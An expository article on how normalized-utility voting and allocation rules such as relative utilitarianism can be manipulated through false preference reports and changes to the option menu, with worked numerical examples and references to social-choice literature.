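# Strategic manipulation of normalized utilities through reported preferences and option menus

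## What does it mean to manipulate normalized utilities?

A normalized utility is a number for how much a person likes an option, on a scale that has the same range or the same spread for everybody. Some rules for group decisions normalize each participant's utilities, add them up and choose the option with the highest total. Voting theorists study such rules as a refinement of range voting, in which voters score every candidate. Computer scientists use them to judge ways of dividing goods, and some philosophers propose them for a person who is torn between several moral theories and wants to give weight to each. The rules are also relevant to AI. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) study sums of many people's utilities with reinforcement learning from human feedback in mind, where developers train language models on people's judgements of the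 models' answers.

Manipulating such a rule means getting a result one likes better without changing anyone's real preferences. A participant can do this by reporting false preferences, and whoever draws up the list of options can do it by changing the list.

### Why the raw numbers have no common unit

Suppose that of three options, Ana likes A best and C least. We can measure how much she likes B by offering her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If she finds the two equally good at p = 0.6, we can write her utilities for A, B and C as 1, 0.6 and 0. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that when a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy a few consistency axioms, the person can be assigned utilities like these and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

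The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, though. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, note that a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is unique only up to an increasing affine transform, so a + bu represents the same preferences as u for any number a and any positive b. Ana's utilities could just as well be 1,000, 600 and 0, or −3, −7 and −13, and they would still represent the same attitude to every lottery. The utilities alone therefore give no meaning to a comparison between people. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, use the example of Alice, who chooses between coffee and tea, and Bob, who chooses between beer and vodka. Nothing in their utility functions could make it true that the difference in utility between Alice's options is twice as large as the difference between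 Bob's.

If a rule adds up the numbers people report, a person can change the outcome by scaling up her own. Suppose Ana values A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben values them at 0.2, 1 and 0. The totals are 1.2, 1.6 and 0, so B wins. If Ana multiplies her numbers by 1,000, the totals become 1,000.2, 601 and 0, and A wins. Any factor above 2 would be enough. Ben can then make B win again by multiplying his own numbers by a million.

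Ana has not lied by exaggerating, because her new numbers describe her preferences as accurately as the old ones. Under a plain sum, she can therefore choose among many honest reports with different consequences. A large electorate doesn't protect against this either. Ge and colleagues give an example in which n − 1 voters prefer one candidate, but a single voter whose utility for the other candidate has no upper bound can outweigh them all.

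### Three ways to fix the scale

Normalization uses a formula to pick one member of each family. A person's utility for option x is u(x), and the menu is the set of options the formula uses. Three formulas matter most.

- Range normalization: r(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u). The worst option on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 1.
- Variance normalization: z(x) = (u(x) − mean of u) / (standard deviation of u). Everyone's numbers then average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.
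- Unit-sum normalization: s(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (sum over the menu of u(y) − min u). The worst option gets 0 and all the numbers together add up to 1.

If a person likes all options equally, each formula would divide by zero. How this case is handled hardly matters, because that person adds the same amount to every option and so cannot affect the winner.

Unit-sum has two versions. The version above goes back to the economist Amartya Sen. MacAskill and colleagues point out that it makes the distance between mean and minimum utility the same for everyone, as long as everyone faces the same number of options. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) call unit-sum the most widely used normalization in their field, which studies how much welfare a voting rule loses when it receives only rankings. But they require only that utilities be non-negative and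 sum to 1, not that the worst option be 0. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities have no natural zero, so dividing by the sum is meaningful only once a zero has been chosen. Adding 1 to all of Ana's utilities, for example, doesn't change her preferences, but it reduces the difference between A and B after division from 0.25 to about 0.09.

The variance formula also assumes that every option on the menu counts equally toward the mean and the spread, whereas MacAskill and colleagues allow weighting options by a prior probability.

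Most of what follows concerns the range formula. Relative utilitarianism is the rule that range-normalizes everyone's utilities and picks the option with the highest sum. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of the axioms of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, and Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, later gave a simpler derivation. The same rule appears in voting theory. Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, studies a system in which voters score candidates from 0 to k and each ballot is then stretched so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes k. This is relative utilitarianism with a scale of 0 to k instead of 0 to 1.

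Only the order of the totals matters, so we can compare options two at a time. A person's weight on a pair is the difference between the two options in that person's normalized report, which is what the person adds to the contest between them. Option x beats option y when the sum of everyone's weights on that pair is positive. Karni and Weymark interpret these weights as differences in probability when reports are honest and use the zero-to-one scale. Ana regards B as equivalent to a 60 percent chance of her favourite, A, so her weight of 0.4 on A over B means that moving from B to A is worth 40 percentage points of probability to her.

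Here are Ana and Ben under all three formulas, with honest reports and rounded figures:

| Normalization | Totals for A, B, C | Ana's weight, A over B | Ben's weight, B over A | Ben's weight divided by Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.20, 1.60, 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Variance | 0.67, 1.55, −2.22 | 0.97 | 1.85 | 1.9 |
| Unit-sum | 0.79, 1.21, 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 2.7 |

B wins every time, but the last column shows that the choice of formula still matters. Ana does worst under unit-sum because she quite likes her second choice, and the 0.6 she gives it uses up part of her fixed total. In a closer contest, the choice of formula could change the winner even if nobody misreported.

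### What normalization is supposed to achieve

Researchers who normalize utilities often give little or no reason for doing so. Aziz collects the reasons in a short note from October 2019, *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. One is scale invariance, meaning that the result should not depend on arbitrary units. Another is that a group may care less about how much utility a person gets than about what fraction of their maximum possible utility they get. A third is fairness, since giving each person the same total to spread over the options resembles giving each person one vote. In some settings, the numbers can also be read as the probability that a person will like an option. The last reason is technical, and Aziz calls it somewhat self-serving. Without bounds on utilities, hardly any theorem about approximately maximal welfare would hold.

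The strategic reason for normalizing utilities is to limit manipulation. Aziz observes that if a rule allocates goods to maximize the plain sum of utilities, an agent who reports the highest number for every item gets every item. Normalization prevents this, though Aziz claims only that it avoids certain trivial manipulations.

Aziz adds another reason to these. Suppose an outcome reaches at least 90 percent of the highest possible sum of normalized utilities. Then no feasible alternative is so good that, even after everyone lost 10 percent of their utility from it, nobody would be worse off than under the chosen outcome and somebody would be better off. If such an alternative existed, 90 percent of its total would exceed the total of the chosen outcome, which contradicts the starting assumption. The guarantee compares each person's utility only with that same person's utility under another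 outcome, so it still holds if anyone's utilities are multiplied by a positive number. This neatly answers critics who reject comparisons between people, but the guarantee covers only the utilities that the rule receives, so it may not hold for people's true utilities if the reports are false.

(Whether normalized utilities measure welfare is a different dispute, in which Karni and Weymark adopt the zero-to-one scale as an explicit moral judgement and MacAskill and colleagues argue that equal variance comes closer to equal say.)

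### The report and the menu

Two ways to gain influence survive the rescaling.

A normalization formula removes only the zero and the unit from a list of utilities. With m options, that leaves m − 2 numbers, which describe where the middle options lie between the best and the worst. With two options, no numbers are left, so everyone who isn't indifferent has a weight of 1 in one direction or the other, and relative utilitarianism becomes majority voting. With three options, one number is left, the position of the middle option, which is why Ana and Ben need a third option, C.

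The range formula gives each person a total weight of 1, divided among the gaps between neighbouring options in their own ranking. Ana puts 0.4 on the gap between A and B and 0.6 on the gap between B and C. Ben, who ranks B first and A second, puts 0.8 on the gap between B and A and 0.2 on the gap between A and C. Multiplying anyone's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change their split, so normalization undoes it completely. But normalization doesn't correct a false split. If Ana claims that B is worth 0.3 to her, the formula leaves her report of 1, 0.3 and 0 unchanged, because it is already normalized, even though it misstates her preferences. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on this family of formulas, states that if a rule never passes over an option that everybody would prefer, no way of normalizing removes the incentive to lie altogether unless one party dictates the result.

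The other way is to change the menu, which can alter the result even if everyone reports their preferences truthfully. The range formula measures Ana's preference for A over B relative to her preference for A over C, although neither she nor Ben wants C and it has no chance of winning. If whoever runs the vote removes C, Ana's weight on A over B rises from 0.4 to 1, while Ben's weight on B over A rises from 0.8 to 1, so a clear win for B becomes a tie.

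Menton studies this second kind of interference as electoral control, in which a chair changes the structure of an election to change its outcome, and distinguishes it from strategic voting, in which voters misstate their own preferences. Under ordinary range voting, removing a losing candidate cannot change the winner, because every other candidate's total stays the same. Removing a loser can change the winner when the rule rescales each ballot to fit the remaining candidates, and Menton notes that this normalization step removes several of range voting's immunities to control. Normalization therefore limits crude exaggeration but also makes a person's influence depend on the list of options. Dhillon and Mertens accept some dependence of this sort as unavoidable, arguing that one can only tell how strongly a person prefers one option to another by bringing in further options.

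To misreport well, a participant needs some idea of what the others will report, and can alter only their own reported utilities. A chair who edits the menu can shift everyone's weights at once, but needs control over the list and a fair idea of where the added or deleted option stands in each person's preferences. One person may hold both powers, such as a committee member who can submit proposals as well as score them.

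### When honesty is safe

Two notions from game theory describe how exposed a rule is to false reports. A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Gains are measured in a person's true utilities, not the ones she reports. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because a voter who reports the wrong favourite can only help the option she likes less.

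An equilibrium is a set of reports, one for each person, such that nobody could get a result they truly prefer by changing only their own report. Under a strategyproof rule, honest reports always form an equilibrium. Honest reports can also form an equilibrium in particular cases under a rule that is not strategyproof, such as when everyone has the same favourite. Everyone in an equilibrium may also be lying, each with good reason given what the others report.

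Both notions take the menu as given. A rule can be strategyproof and still leave the chair with a great deal of power. In a majority vote between two options, for example, no voter gains by lying, but whoever chose the options may have already largely determined the outcome.

With the menu fixed at A, B and C, Ben has no reason to change his honest report under relative utilitarianism, since he already gets his favorite option. Ana does, because she can make A win by understating how much she likes B. Their honest reports are therefore not an equilibrium.

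## How does one person gain by misreporting to a zero-to-one scale?

With honest reports, B beats A by 1.6 to 1.2. Suppose Ana claims that B is worth no more to her than C, and reports 1, 0 and 0 for A, B and C. B's total falls to 1.0, A's stays at 1.2, and A wins. Ana gets an option she values at 1 instead of one she values at 0.6.

The lie raises her weight on A over B from 0.4 to 1, which is more than Ben's 0.8 on the other side. She didn't have to go all the way to 0, since any report for B below 0.2 would have been enough. But the extra weight has a price. Ana has now put her whole weight of 1 on the gap between A and B, so she no longer helps B against C. Here that costs her nothing, because Ben ranks C last too and C cannot win. (Ben can answer with a lie of his own, by scoring A at 0, which produces a tie.)

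The scale still caps Ana's weight on any pair at 1, so lying can multiply her influence on this contest by at most 2.5.

A single lie can also decide a larger vote. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes a vote on a scale from 0 to 100 in which one strategic voter makes B win by two points although everyone else prefers A. Suppose 98 voters score A, B and C at 100, 99 and 0, and one more voter values them at 50, 100 and 0. If that voter reports honestly, A wins by 9,850 to 9,802. If the voter scores A at 0 instead, B wins by 9,802 to 9,800. Every ballot already runs from 0 to 100, so normalization changes nothing. The paper notes that exaggeration under range voting always helps a voter's preferred candidate against a rival, unless the voter already gives the preferred candidate the top score and the rival the bottom score.

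### The best report for one person among many

Ana knew what Ben would report. In a larger group, a voter has to guess what others will report, but she can ignore most possibilities because her own report matters only if two options are nearly tied for first place. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, recalls the American presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush's certified margin over Al Gore in Florida was 537 votes, and 97,421 people there voted for Ralph Nader. Critics often called the Nader voters irrational for ignoring the one event in which their votes would matter, a near tie between Bush and Gore.

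We can turn this reasoning into a formula. The pivot probability p(x,y) is the chance that x and y are so nearly tied for first place that one person's report decides between them, if that person puts the full weight of 1 on the pair. Like *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993), the formula assumes that voters act on their preferences and on how likely they think each pair of candidates is to be in contention.

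In a large group, the gap between two totals can take many values, and the small gaps that one ballot could close are all about equally likely. Half the weight therefore gives about half the chance of deciding the result. If Ana's normalized report for option x is r(x), her weight on x over y is r(x) − r(y), and what she expects to gain from that pair is about

p(x,y) × (r(x) − r(y)) × (u(x) − u(y)).

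If we add this up over all pairs and collect the terms that contain r(x), we find that raising r(x) from 0 to 1 is worth

g(x) = sum over y of p(x,y) × (u(x) − u(y)).

A voter gains by raising the report for x when g(x) is positive and by lowering it when g(x) is negative. Since g(x) doesn't depend on r(x), the voter gains most by moving the report all the way to 1 or 0. The best report for every option is therefore 0 or 1, unless g(x) is zero, in which case the report makes no difference.

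Normalization leaves such a ballot unchanged. Each pair adds some amount to g for one option and subtracts the same amount for the other, so the values of g sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one option gets 1 and at least one gets 0, so the ballot already runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that Ana is one of many voters, still with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and that she expects a near tie between A and B with probability 3 percent and each of the other two near ties with probability 1 percent. (These chances are far too high for a national election, but only their ratios affect her choice.) Then:

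- g(A) = 0.03 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.022
- g(B) = 0.03 × (−0.4) + 0.01 × 0.6 = −0.006
- g(C) = 0.01 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−0.6) = −0.016

She should report 1, 0 and 0, as she did against Ben. If she raises her estimate of the probability of a near tie between B and C to 3 percent, g(B) becomes +0.006 and she should report 1, 1 and 0. The table shows her expected gain over not voting for each report under both beliefs.

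| Ana's report for A, B, C | A–B tie 3%, B–C tie 1% | A–B tie 3%, B–C tie 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 (honest) | 0.0184 | 0.0256 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.0220 | 0.0220 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.0160 | 0.0280 |

The honest report comes second both times. Its value is a weighted average of the two extreme reports' values, so it can't beat the better extreme, but it does beat the worse one. A voter who has little idea which near tie is more likely loses little by being honest, and she avoids the risk of picking the wrong extreme.

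The blog post *range voting harmful* (2024) also concludes that scores should go to 0 or 1, but from a simpler model. In it, a voter wants to have given 1 to whichever of the top two candidates she prefers and 0 to the other, and she minimizes the expected distance from those ideal scores. This ignores how strongly she prefers one candidate to the other. If x is somewhat more likely to be in the top two with a rival she likes slightly more than with one she likes far less, she gives x a 0, while a voter who maximizes expected utility may give x a 1. Both voters give extreme scores because both objectives are linear in the scores.

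A voter's best scores don't always follow her own ranking, as the post also observes. Suppose a voter values K, L, M and N at 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and expects a near tie either between K and L or between M and N. She should give 1 to K and M and 0 to L and N, although she prefers L to M. This can't happen with three options, because g is never negative for a voter's favourite and never positive for her least favourite.

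The argument assumes that a voter can choose each number separately. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies people who divide goods under relative utilitarianism and may report only increasing, concave utility functions. Under such a function, more is always better, and further units never add more than earlier ones. The function can't jump from 0 to 1 partway along, so people have fewer ways to misreport.

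### How much a voter needs to know

The value g(x) is positive exactly when x is better than a weighted average of its rivals, with each rival weighted by the chance that it is the one nearly tied with x. Several simple rules estimate this threshold, which is useful because ten options already form 45 pairs.

If all near ties are equally likely, the threshold is the voter's mean utility over all the options. *Range voting optimal strategy theorem* (Smith, 2009) states this result for a large electorate in which everyone else votes at random. Ana's mean is about 0.53, so if she knew nothing about the race, her best lie would be to overstate how much she likes B by reporting it as 1, whereas against Ben she gained by understating it.

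This is different from rounding each utility to the nearer end of the scale. Lehtinen (2010) treats rounding as sincere behaviour in approval voting, where voters vote for as many candidates as they like. Sincere voters vote for every candidate above the midpoint of their utility scale. He contrasts this with voting by expected gain. Ana would always approve of B under the midpoint rule, but if she voted by expected gain, she would not approve of B when she expected a near tie between A and B.

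A voter who has seen polls can use the expected value of the winner as a cutoff. Shentrup (2008), in *Range Voting "threshhold strategy" made easy*, on a website that campaigns for range voting, recommends giving the top score to every candidate better than that value and the bottom score to the rest. In his example from the 2008 Democratic primaries, he rates Dodd 10, Gravel 9, Obama 8, Richardson 6, Kucinich 5, Biden 3, Edwards 1 and Clinton 0, and gives Obama a 45 percent chance of winning, Clinton 43 and Edwards 12. The expected value is 3.72, so everyone from Dodd to Kucinich gets the top score. The shortcut exactly matches the formula if each candidate's chance of a near tie with any given rival is proportional to that rival's chance of winning.

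Laslier derives a rule that needs even less information. A voter should approve of everyone she prefers to the expected winner and of nobody she likes less. She should approve of the expected winner only if she prefers that candidate to the expected runner-up. In his model, each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. As the electorate grows, the probability of a tie among three or more candidates becomes negligible compared with that of a two-way tie. For any trailing candidate, a near tie with the leader also becomes overwhelmingly more likely than a near tie with anyone else. One term then dominates the sum in g(x). Durand, Macé and Núñez call assumptions of this kind the ordering conditions.

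The two rules give different results for Shentrup's own ballot. Under Laslier's rule, only Dodd, Gravel and Obama get the top score, because the voter likes Richardson and Kucinich less than Obama, the favourite to win. The difference matters if Richardson unexpectedly comes close to winning. Helping him would lose the voter 2 points if his rival were Obama and gain her 6 if it were Clinton, so (leaving Edwards aside) she should help him unless Obama is more than three times as likely as Clinton to be the rival. That is hard to believe when their chances are 45 and 43 percent. Laslier gets his much larger ratio by assuming independent recording errors, which average out in a big electorate. A pollster's error doesn't average out in this way, so Shentrup's threshold seems the better guide for a close race.

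Laslier concedes that it may seem unrealistic for voters to base their choices on an event as rare as a near tie. He answers that the resulting rule is easy to follow and matches a psychological theory in which people choose by eliminating options one step at a time.

### Small groups

In a small group, extreme reports can be a mistake. Suppose Ana votes with two others and thinks their combined totals for A, B and C are equally likely to be (1.0, 1.3, 0) or (0, 1.0, 1.2). In the first case, she can make A win by reporting B below 0.7. In the second case, A cannot win, but she can make B beat C by reporting B above 0.2. Her honest report of 0.6 does both. If she reported 0, C would win in the second case, and if she reported 1, B would win in the first.

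The earlier derivation doesn't apply here because only two gaps are possible, so doubling Ana's weight doesn't double her chance of deciding the result. *Preference Intensity Representation*, a paper on strategic overstatement in large elections, says that its results do not hold for small electorates, and *Overstating* reports that voters need not overstate when there are few of them. A committee member can still gain by lying, though. If the first case had required a report below 0.5, Ana would have done best with a moderate lie such as 0.4.

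### Gaining weight by hiding an extreme

One might expect a liar to exaggerate how terrible the worst option is. Under range normalization, this often backfires.

Suppose Mia values A, B and D at 0, 1 and −4. Her range is 5, so her normalized utilities are 0.8, 1 and 0, and her weight on B over A is 0.2. If she reports D at 0, the same as A, that weight rises to 1, and if she reports D at −9, it falls to 0.1. In general, if she reports D at −d while leaving A at 0 and B at 1, her weight is 1/(1 + d).

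D is the bottom of Mia's scale, and the further she places it from the other options, the smaller the differences between them look. Moving the top option further away has the same effect. Someone who values A, B and E at 0, 1 and 5 also has a weight of 0.2 on B over A, and can raise it to 1 by denying that E is any better than B. Ana's lie worked in this way too, since she denied that C was worse than B. In each case the person claims to be indifferent between two options, without reversing a preference. Mia says only that she doesn't mind whether she gets A or D, and that claim is hard to disprove.

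This exposes a weakness in how Dhillon and Mertens use further options to measure strength of preference. If those options have no chance of winning, lying about them has no downside.

The lie stops being free when D might win. By placing A level with D, Mia gives up her weight of 0.8 on A over D. The formula shows when this is worth it:

g(A) = −1 × p(A,B) + 4 × p(A,D).

She should report A as 0 only if a near tie between A and B is more than four times as likely as one between A and D. If the probabilities are 4 percent and 0.5 percent, g(A) is −0.02 and the lie benefits her. If they are 4 percent and 2 percent, g(A) is +0.04 and she should report A as 1 instead, which hides her preference for B over A but gives both her full support against D.

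Misreporting can backfire if Mia misjudges the chance of a near tie. If she scores A at 0 because she thinks a near tie between A and D has a 0.5 percent chance, she expects to gain 0.016 over an honest report. If the true chance is 2 percent, she loses 0.032 on average. The more she dislikes D, the more certain she should be that D can't win before she hides how much she dislikes it.

### Changing one's preferences instead of lying

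Even if a rule could detect every lie, a person would still have a reason to acquire extreme preferences. If Ana really came to see B as no better than C, her honest report would be 1, 0 and 0, and A would win. By her current preferences, this result is as good as the one she could get by lying.

If Ana actually changed her preferences instead of lying about them, she would still gain in this vote, but she would also use the new preferences in every later choice, whereas a liar goes on using her old ones. The changed Ana would turn down a guaranteed B for a 1 percent chance of A and a 99 percent chance of C. By her present preferences, that gamble is worth 0.01 and B is worth 0.6. The change might not even help in the next vote, because if that vote is between B and C, she would do better to value B as much as A.

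People can seldom choose their own preferences, but someone who chooses a representative can act on this incentive more easily. A faction that has to send a truthful delegate to a committee can pick one who sincerely sees no value in compromise, and the owner of a software agent may be able to rewrite its objective. The incentive is a weak explanation for black-and-white political thinking in a mass election, because a voter has a tiny chance of deciding the result, while her distorted preferences would affect all her other decisions.

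## What happens when everyone misreports?

Ana's lie worked because Ben was honest. If he expects it, he can respond by scoring A at 0. The table shows their true utilities for each combination of honest and exaggerated reports, with a fair coin to break ties.

| | Ben honest: 0.2, 1, 0 | Ben exaggerates: 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana honest: 1, 0.6, 0 | B wins. Ana 0.6, Ben 1, total 1.6 | B wins. Ana 0.6, Ben 1, total 1.6 |
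| Ana exaggerates: 1, 0, 0 | A wins. Ana 1, Ben 0.2, total 1.2 | A and B tie. Ana 0.8, Ben 0.6, total 1.4 |

When both exaggerate, their reports are an equilibrium. To check this, we must consider every report Ana could send, not only the two in the table. Ben has given 1 to B and 0 to A, so A's total can't rise above 1 and B's can't fall below 1. The best Ana can do for A is a tie, which she gets by giving 1 to A and 0 to B. If she gave A any less or B any more, she would lose the tie and get at most 0.6 instead of 0.8. If she raised C to 1, she would only add C to the tie. Ben is in the same position. The tie is worth 0.6 to him, and if he gave A any support, A would win and he would get 0.2.

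Ana gains 0.2 and Ben loses 0.4 compared with when both are honest. Ana prefers the coin toss to a certain B, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both were honest. Ben's lie also undoes half the damage from Ana's, since the total would be 1.2 if only she lied.

How strongly they prefer one option to the other no longer affects the result. If Ana valued B at 0.99, she would still do best to score it at 0, and a coin toss would still decide between A and B. The expected total would be about 1.6, compared with 1.99 if B were chosen for certain.

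In another equilibrium, Ben gets his way with a threat. Suppose he scores A at 0 and both B and C at 1, as if he liked C as much as B. If Ana scores B at 0, all three options tie at 1, and the tie is worth only 0.53 to her. She does better to report honestly and let B win. Game theorists usually set such equilibria aside, because Ben dislikes C and would never do worse by scoring it at 0. If both people give 1 to their favourite and 0 to C, the coin toss is the only equilibrium.

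### From a fine scale to approval voting

In *Preference Intensity Representation* (2014), Núñez and Laslier ask whether it is useful to let strategic voters express nuanced opinions. They study additive rules, under which voters give points to candidates and the candidate with the most points wins. These rules differ only in the ballots they permit. A ballot is extremal if it distinguishes between candidates and isn't a weighted average of other permitted ballots. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ballot (10, 6, 0) is not extremal, because it is 60 percent of (10, 10, 0) plus 40 percent of (10, 0, 0). The extremal ballots on this scale give every candidate either 0 or 10, with at least one of each.

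The theorem is that two rules with the same extremal ballots, up to a change of unit, are strategically equivalent in large elections. Every equilibrium under one rule then has a counterpart under the other, with the same likely winners and the same beliefs about which near ties to expect. Dividing the extremal ballots of the 0-to-10 scale by 10 gives the ballots of approval voting, so strategic voters gain nothing from having a fine rating scale instead of a yes or no for each candidate. The same is true of relative utilitarianism with reports on a finite scale. Dhillon and Mertens had already suspected this, except perhaps for very small groups.

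In this model, an election is large if the pivot-probability formula holds, so a voter's chance of deciding a contest between two candidates is proportional to the difference between the points she gives them. All voters have the same beliefs about pivot probabilities, and these beliefs satisfy the ordering conditions, under which a candidate with a lower expected score is far less likely to be in a near tie for first place than one with a higher expected score.

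The proof relies mainly on proportionality, which makes a mixed ballot worth exactly the weighted average of the ballots it combines. Suppose that 1,000 voters like Ana all cast 10, 6, 0 in an equilibrium. They must be indifferent between 10, 10, 0 and 10, 0, 0, since otherwise they would switch to the better one. If 600 of them instead cast 10, 10, 0 and the other 400 cast 10, 0, 0, every candidate's total stays the same, so the same near ties remain likely and nobody else has a reason to change. We can turn any equilibrium into one with only extremal ballots by repeating this step. We then pass from one rule to the other by multiplying all the ballots by the same number, which changes neither the order of the candidates nor anyone's best reply.

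The theorem implies only that if moderate ballots can elect a candidate in equilibrium, extreme ballots can too. It doesn't imply that voters will always use the ends of the scale, and how they fill in real ballots is an empirical question.

Unit-sum normalization gives a different result. It resembles cumulative voting, in which voters distribute a fixed number of points. The only extremal ballots put all the points on one candidate, so in large elections cumulative voting is strategically equivalent to plurality voting, where each person votes for a single candidate. Plurality is a much worse rule because voters abandon anyone they expect to lose, and these expectations can be self-fulfilling. Any candidate can win in some equilibrium except one who would lose a majority vote against every rival. So if voters are strategic, choosing between the range and unit-sum formulas is in effect choosing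 between approval and plurality voting.

### Why committees can differ

The equivalence fails when there are few voters, because a moderate ballot can then be best, as in Ana's group of three. In an example from *Preference Intensity Representation*, seven voters can give each of three candidates 0, 1 or 2 points. Two of the voters value X, Y and Z at 0, 6 and 1. In equilibrium, each of these two faces six other voters who together give X 6 points, Z 5 points, and Y 2, 3 or 4 points with equal probability, because one of the six randomizes.

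| This voter's ballot for X, Y, Z | Y has 2 points | Y has 3 points | Y has 4 points | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | X wins | X wins | X and Y tie | 1.00 |
| 0, 2, 1 | X and Z tie | X and Z tie | All three tie | 1.11 |
| 0, 2, 2 | Z wins | Z wins | Z wins | 1.00 |

One point for Z is enough to stop X from winning outright, while two points would make Z win even when Y had a chance. A finer scale can therefore help a committee member, although *Overstating* finds that adding grades doesn't significantly change the set of possible winners in small electorates.

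### Dividing goods

The results so far concern a choice from a short list. If people divide goods instead, each person can report a curve showing how their utility rises with the amount they get.

Suppose Ana and Ben divide a cake. Ana's utility from a share x is √x, and Ben's utility equals his share. If both report honestly, relative utilitarianism maximizes √x + (1 − x), so Ana gets a quarter and Ben gets three quarters. But Ana can claim that her utility rises steadily until she has 90 percent of the cake and that she has no use for the rest. Each slice up to that point then seems worth slightly more to her than to Ben, so she gets 90 percent.

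The forum post *Lying in negotiations* argues that every bargaining rule has this weakness. A liar who knows the other person's utility function can pretend to have whatever preferences would lead to the outcome the liar wants.

Ben can protect himself by claiming that half the cake would satisfy him completely. His reported utility then rises at a rate of 2 per cake until he has half the cake, and is flat after that. Giving Ana more than half would reduce his reported utility at that same rate, and no concave report from her that runs from 0 to 1 can rise that fast beyond the halfway point. Ben therefore gets at least half, whatever Ana reports. Ana can protect herself in the same way, so they each get half in every equilibrium, however much their true utility curves differ.

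Sobel proves a result of this kind for any number of people and goods, if everyone must report an increasing, concave utility function. Any constrained equal-income competitive allocation is an equilibrium outcome, and under certain conditions these are the only outcomes of equilibria in which nobody randomizes. In such an allocation, everyone has the same budget and buys the bundle they like best, at prices that make total purchases equal supply. "Constrained" means that nobody may plan to buy more of a good than there is.

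For example, suppose Ana and Ben divide a kilo of cherries and a kilo of pears. Ana would get a utility of 0.9 from all the cherries and 0.1 from all the pears, and Ben would get 0.6 and 0.4. Smaller amounts give them proportionally less. With honest reports, Ana gets all the cherries and Ben gets all the pears, for utilities of 0.9 and 0.4. If instead the cherries cost 0.6, the pears cost 0.4, and each person has a budget of 0.5, Ana buys five sixths of the cherries, and Ben buys the rest of the cherries and all the pears. Their utilities are then 0.75 and 0.5.

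They can reach this division in equilibrium by telling the same lie. Each claims that a bundle is worth twice its market price, up to a maximum of 1. As with the cake, neither can then get a bundle worth more than half the total at those prices, so neither can do better than the bundle they would have bought. These reports make all divisions into two halves of equal market value look equally good, so something has to break the tie.

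In these equilibria, the reports contain prices but no information about how strongly either person feels. What people buy from equal budgets depends only on how they rank bundles, not on their attitudes to lotteries, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities were meant to capture. So although relative utilitarianism is designed to use strength of preference, here it produces an allocation that a market could have reached from rankings alone.

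In that allocation, nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off, and nobody prefers another person's bundle, since everyone could have afforded it. In the example, the total falls from 1.3 to 1.25, but Ben, who did worse when everyone reported honestly, gains 0.1.

The result doesn't depend much on adding utilities. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) had found the same equilibrium outcomes for two people under a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of their gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each person the same fraction of their greatest possible gain. In Sobel's game, people submit tie-breaking rules along with their utility functions. *Coalitional Fairness and Distortion of Utilities* (Lahiri, 1989) reached the same conclusion for another family of solutions.

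*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the argument to any number of people and to every bargaining rule that wastes nothing and leaves nobody worse off, by their own report, than if talks failed. Suppose everyone starts with a bundle, and all but one of them report that a bundle's utility is its market price. The rule must then give each of them a bundle worth at least as much, at market prices, as the one they started with. The last person's share therefore can't cost more than their own starting bundle, so lying can't get them anything beyond their budget.

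The best lie depends on the rule, though. When two people divide a single good by Nash's rule, each does best to report a straight line, meaning that every slice is worth the same. Under relative utilitarianism, a straight line doesn't protect against the other person's lie, as Ben found when he reported one honestly and Ana claimed 90 percent. The best defence there is to claim that a fair share is enough. Under either rule, if both people tell the lie that suits it, they divide the good equally.

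This outcome depends on limiting which lies people can tell. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) allows reports that aren't concave, so a person can claim to value later slices more than earlier ones. Two people bargaining by Nash's rule can then reach, in equilibrium, any efficient division that both like at least as much as a coin toss for everything. Whoever can commit to a report first has an advantage.

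Misreporting defeats a rule that simply adds up reported utilities, but a different procedure might avoid the problem. Peitler (2023) constructs a multi-stage game whose equilibrium yields the relative utilitarian bargaining outcome itself. Such games usually require the participants to know a good deal about one another's preferences.

### Is mutual exaggeration harmful?

If total normalized utility is the right measure of welfare, lying can't improve on honesty under relative utilitarianism, because honest reports already produce the option with the highest total. If people's true stakes differ, a lie can help by accident. Suppose everything matters ten times as much to Ana as to Ben. Then A is better than B, by 10.2 to 7, and Ana's lie gets A chosen. But she would have told the same lie if her stakes had been a tenth of his, so there is no general reason to expect lies to favour the people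 with more at stake.

Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, defends strategic voting more broadly. He argues that strength of preference matters and that the best candidate is the one with the highest total utility. Under many voting rules, voters report only a ranking or a favourite. Strategic voters still reveal something about their strength of preference, because they are more willing to support a second choice they like a lot than one they barely tolerate. Widely liked candidates therefore gain more strategic votes than candidates with devoted supporters and many opponents.

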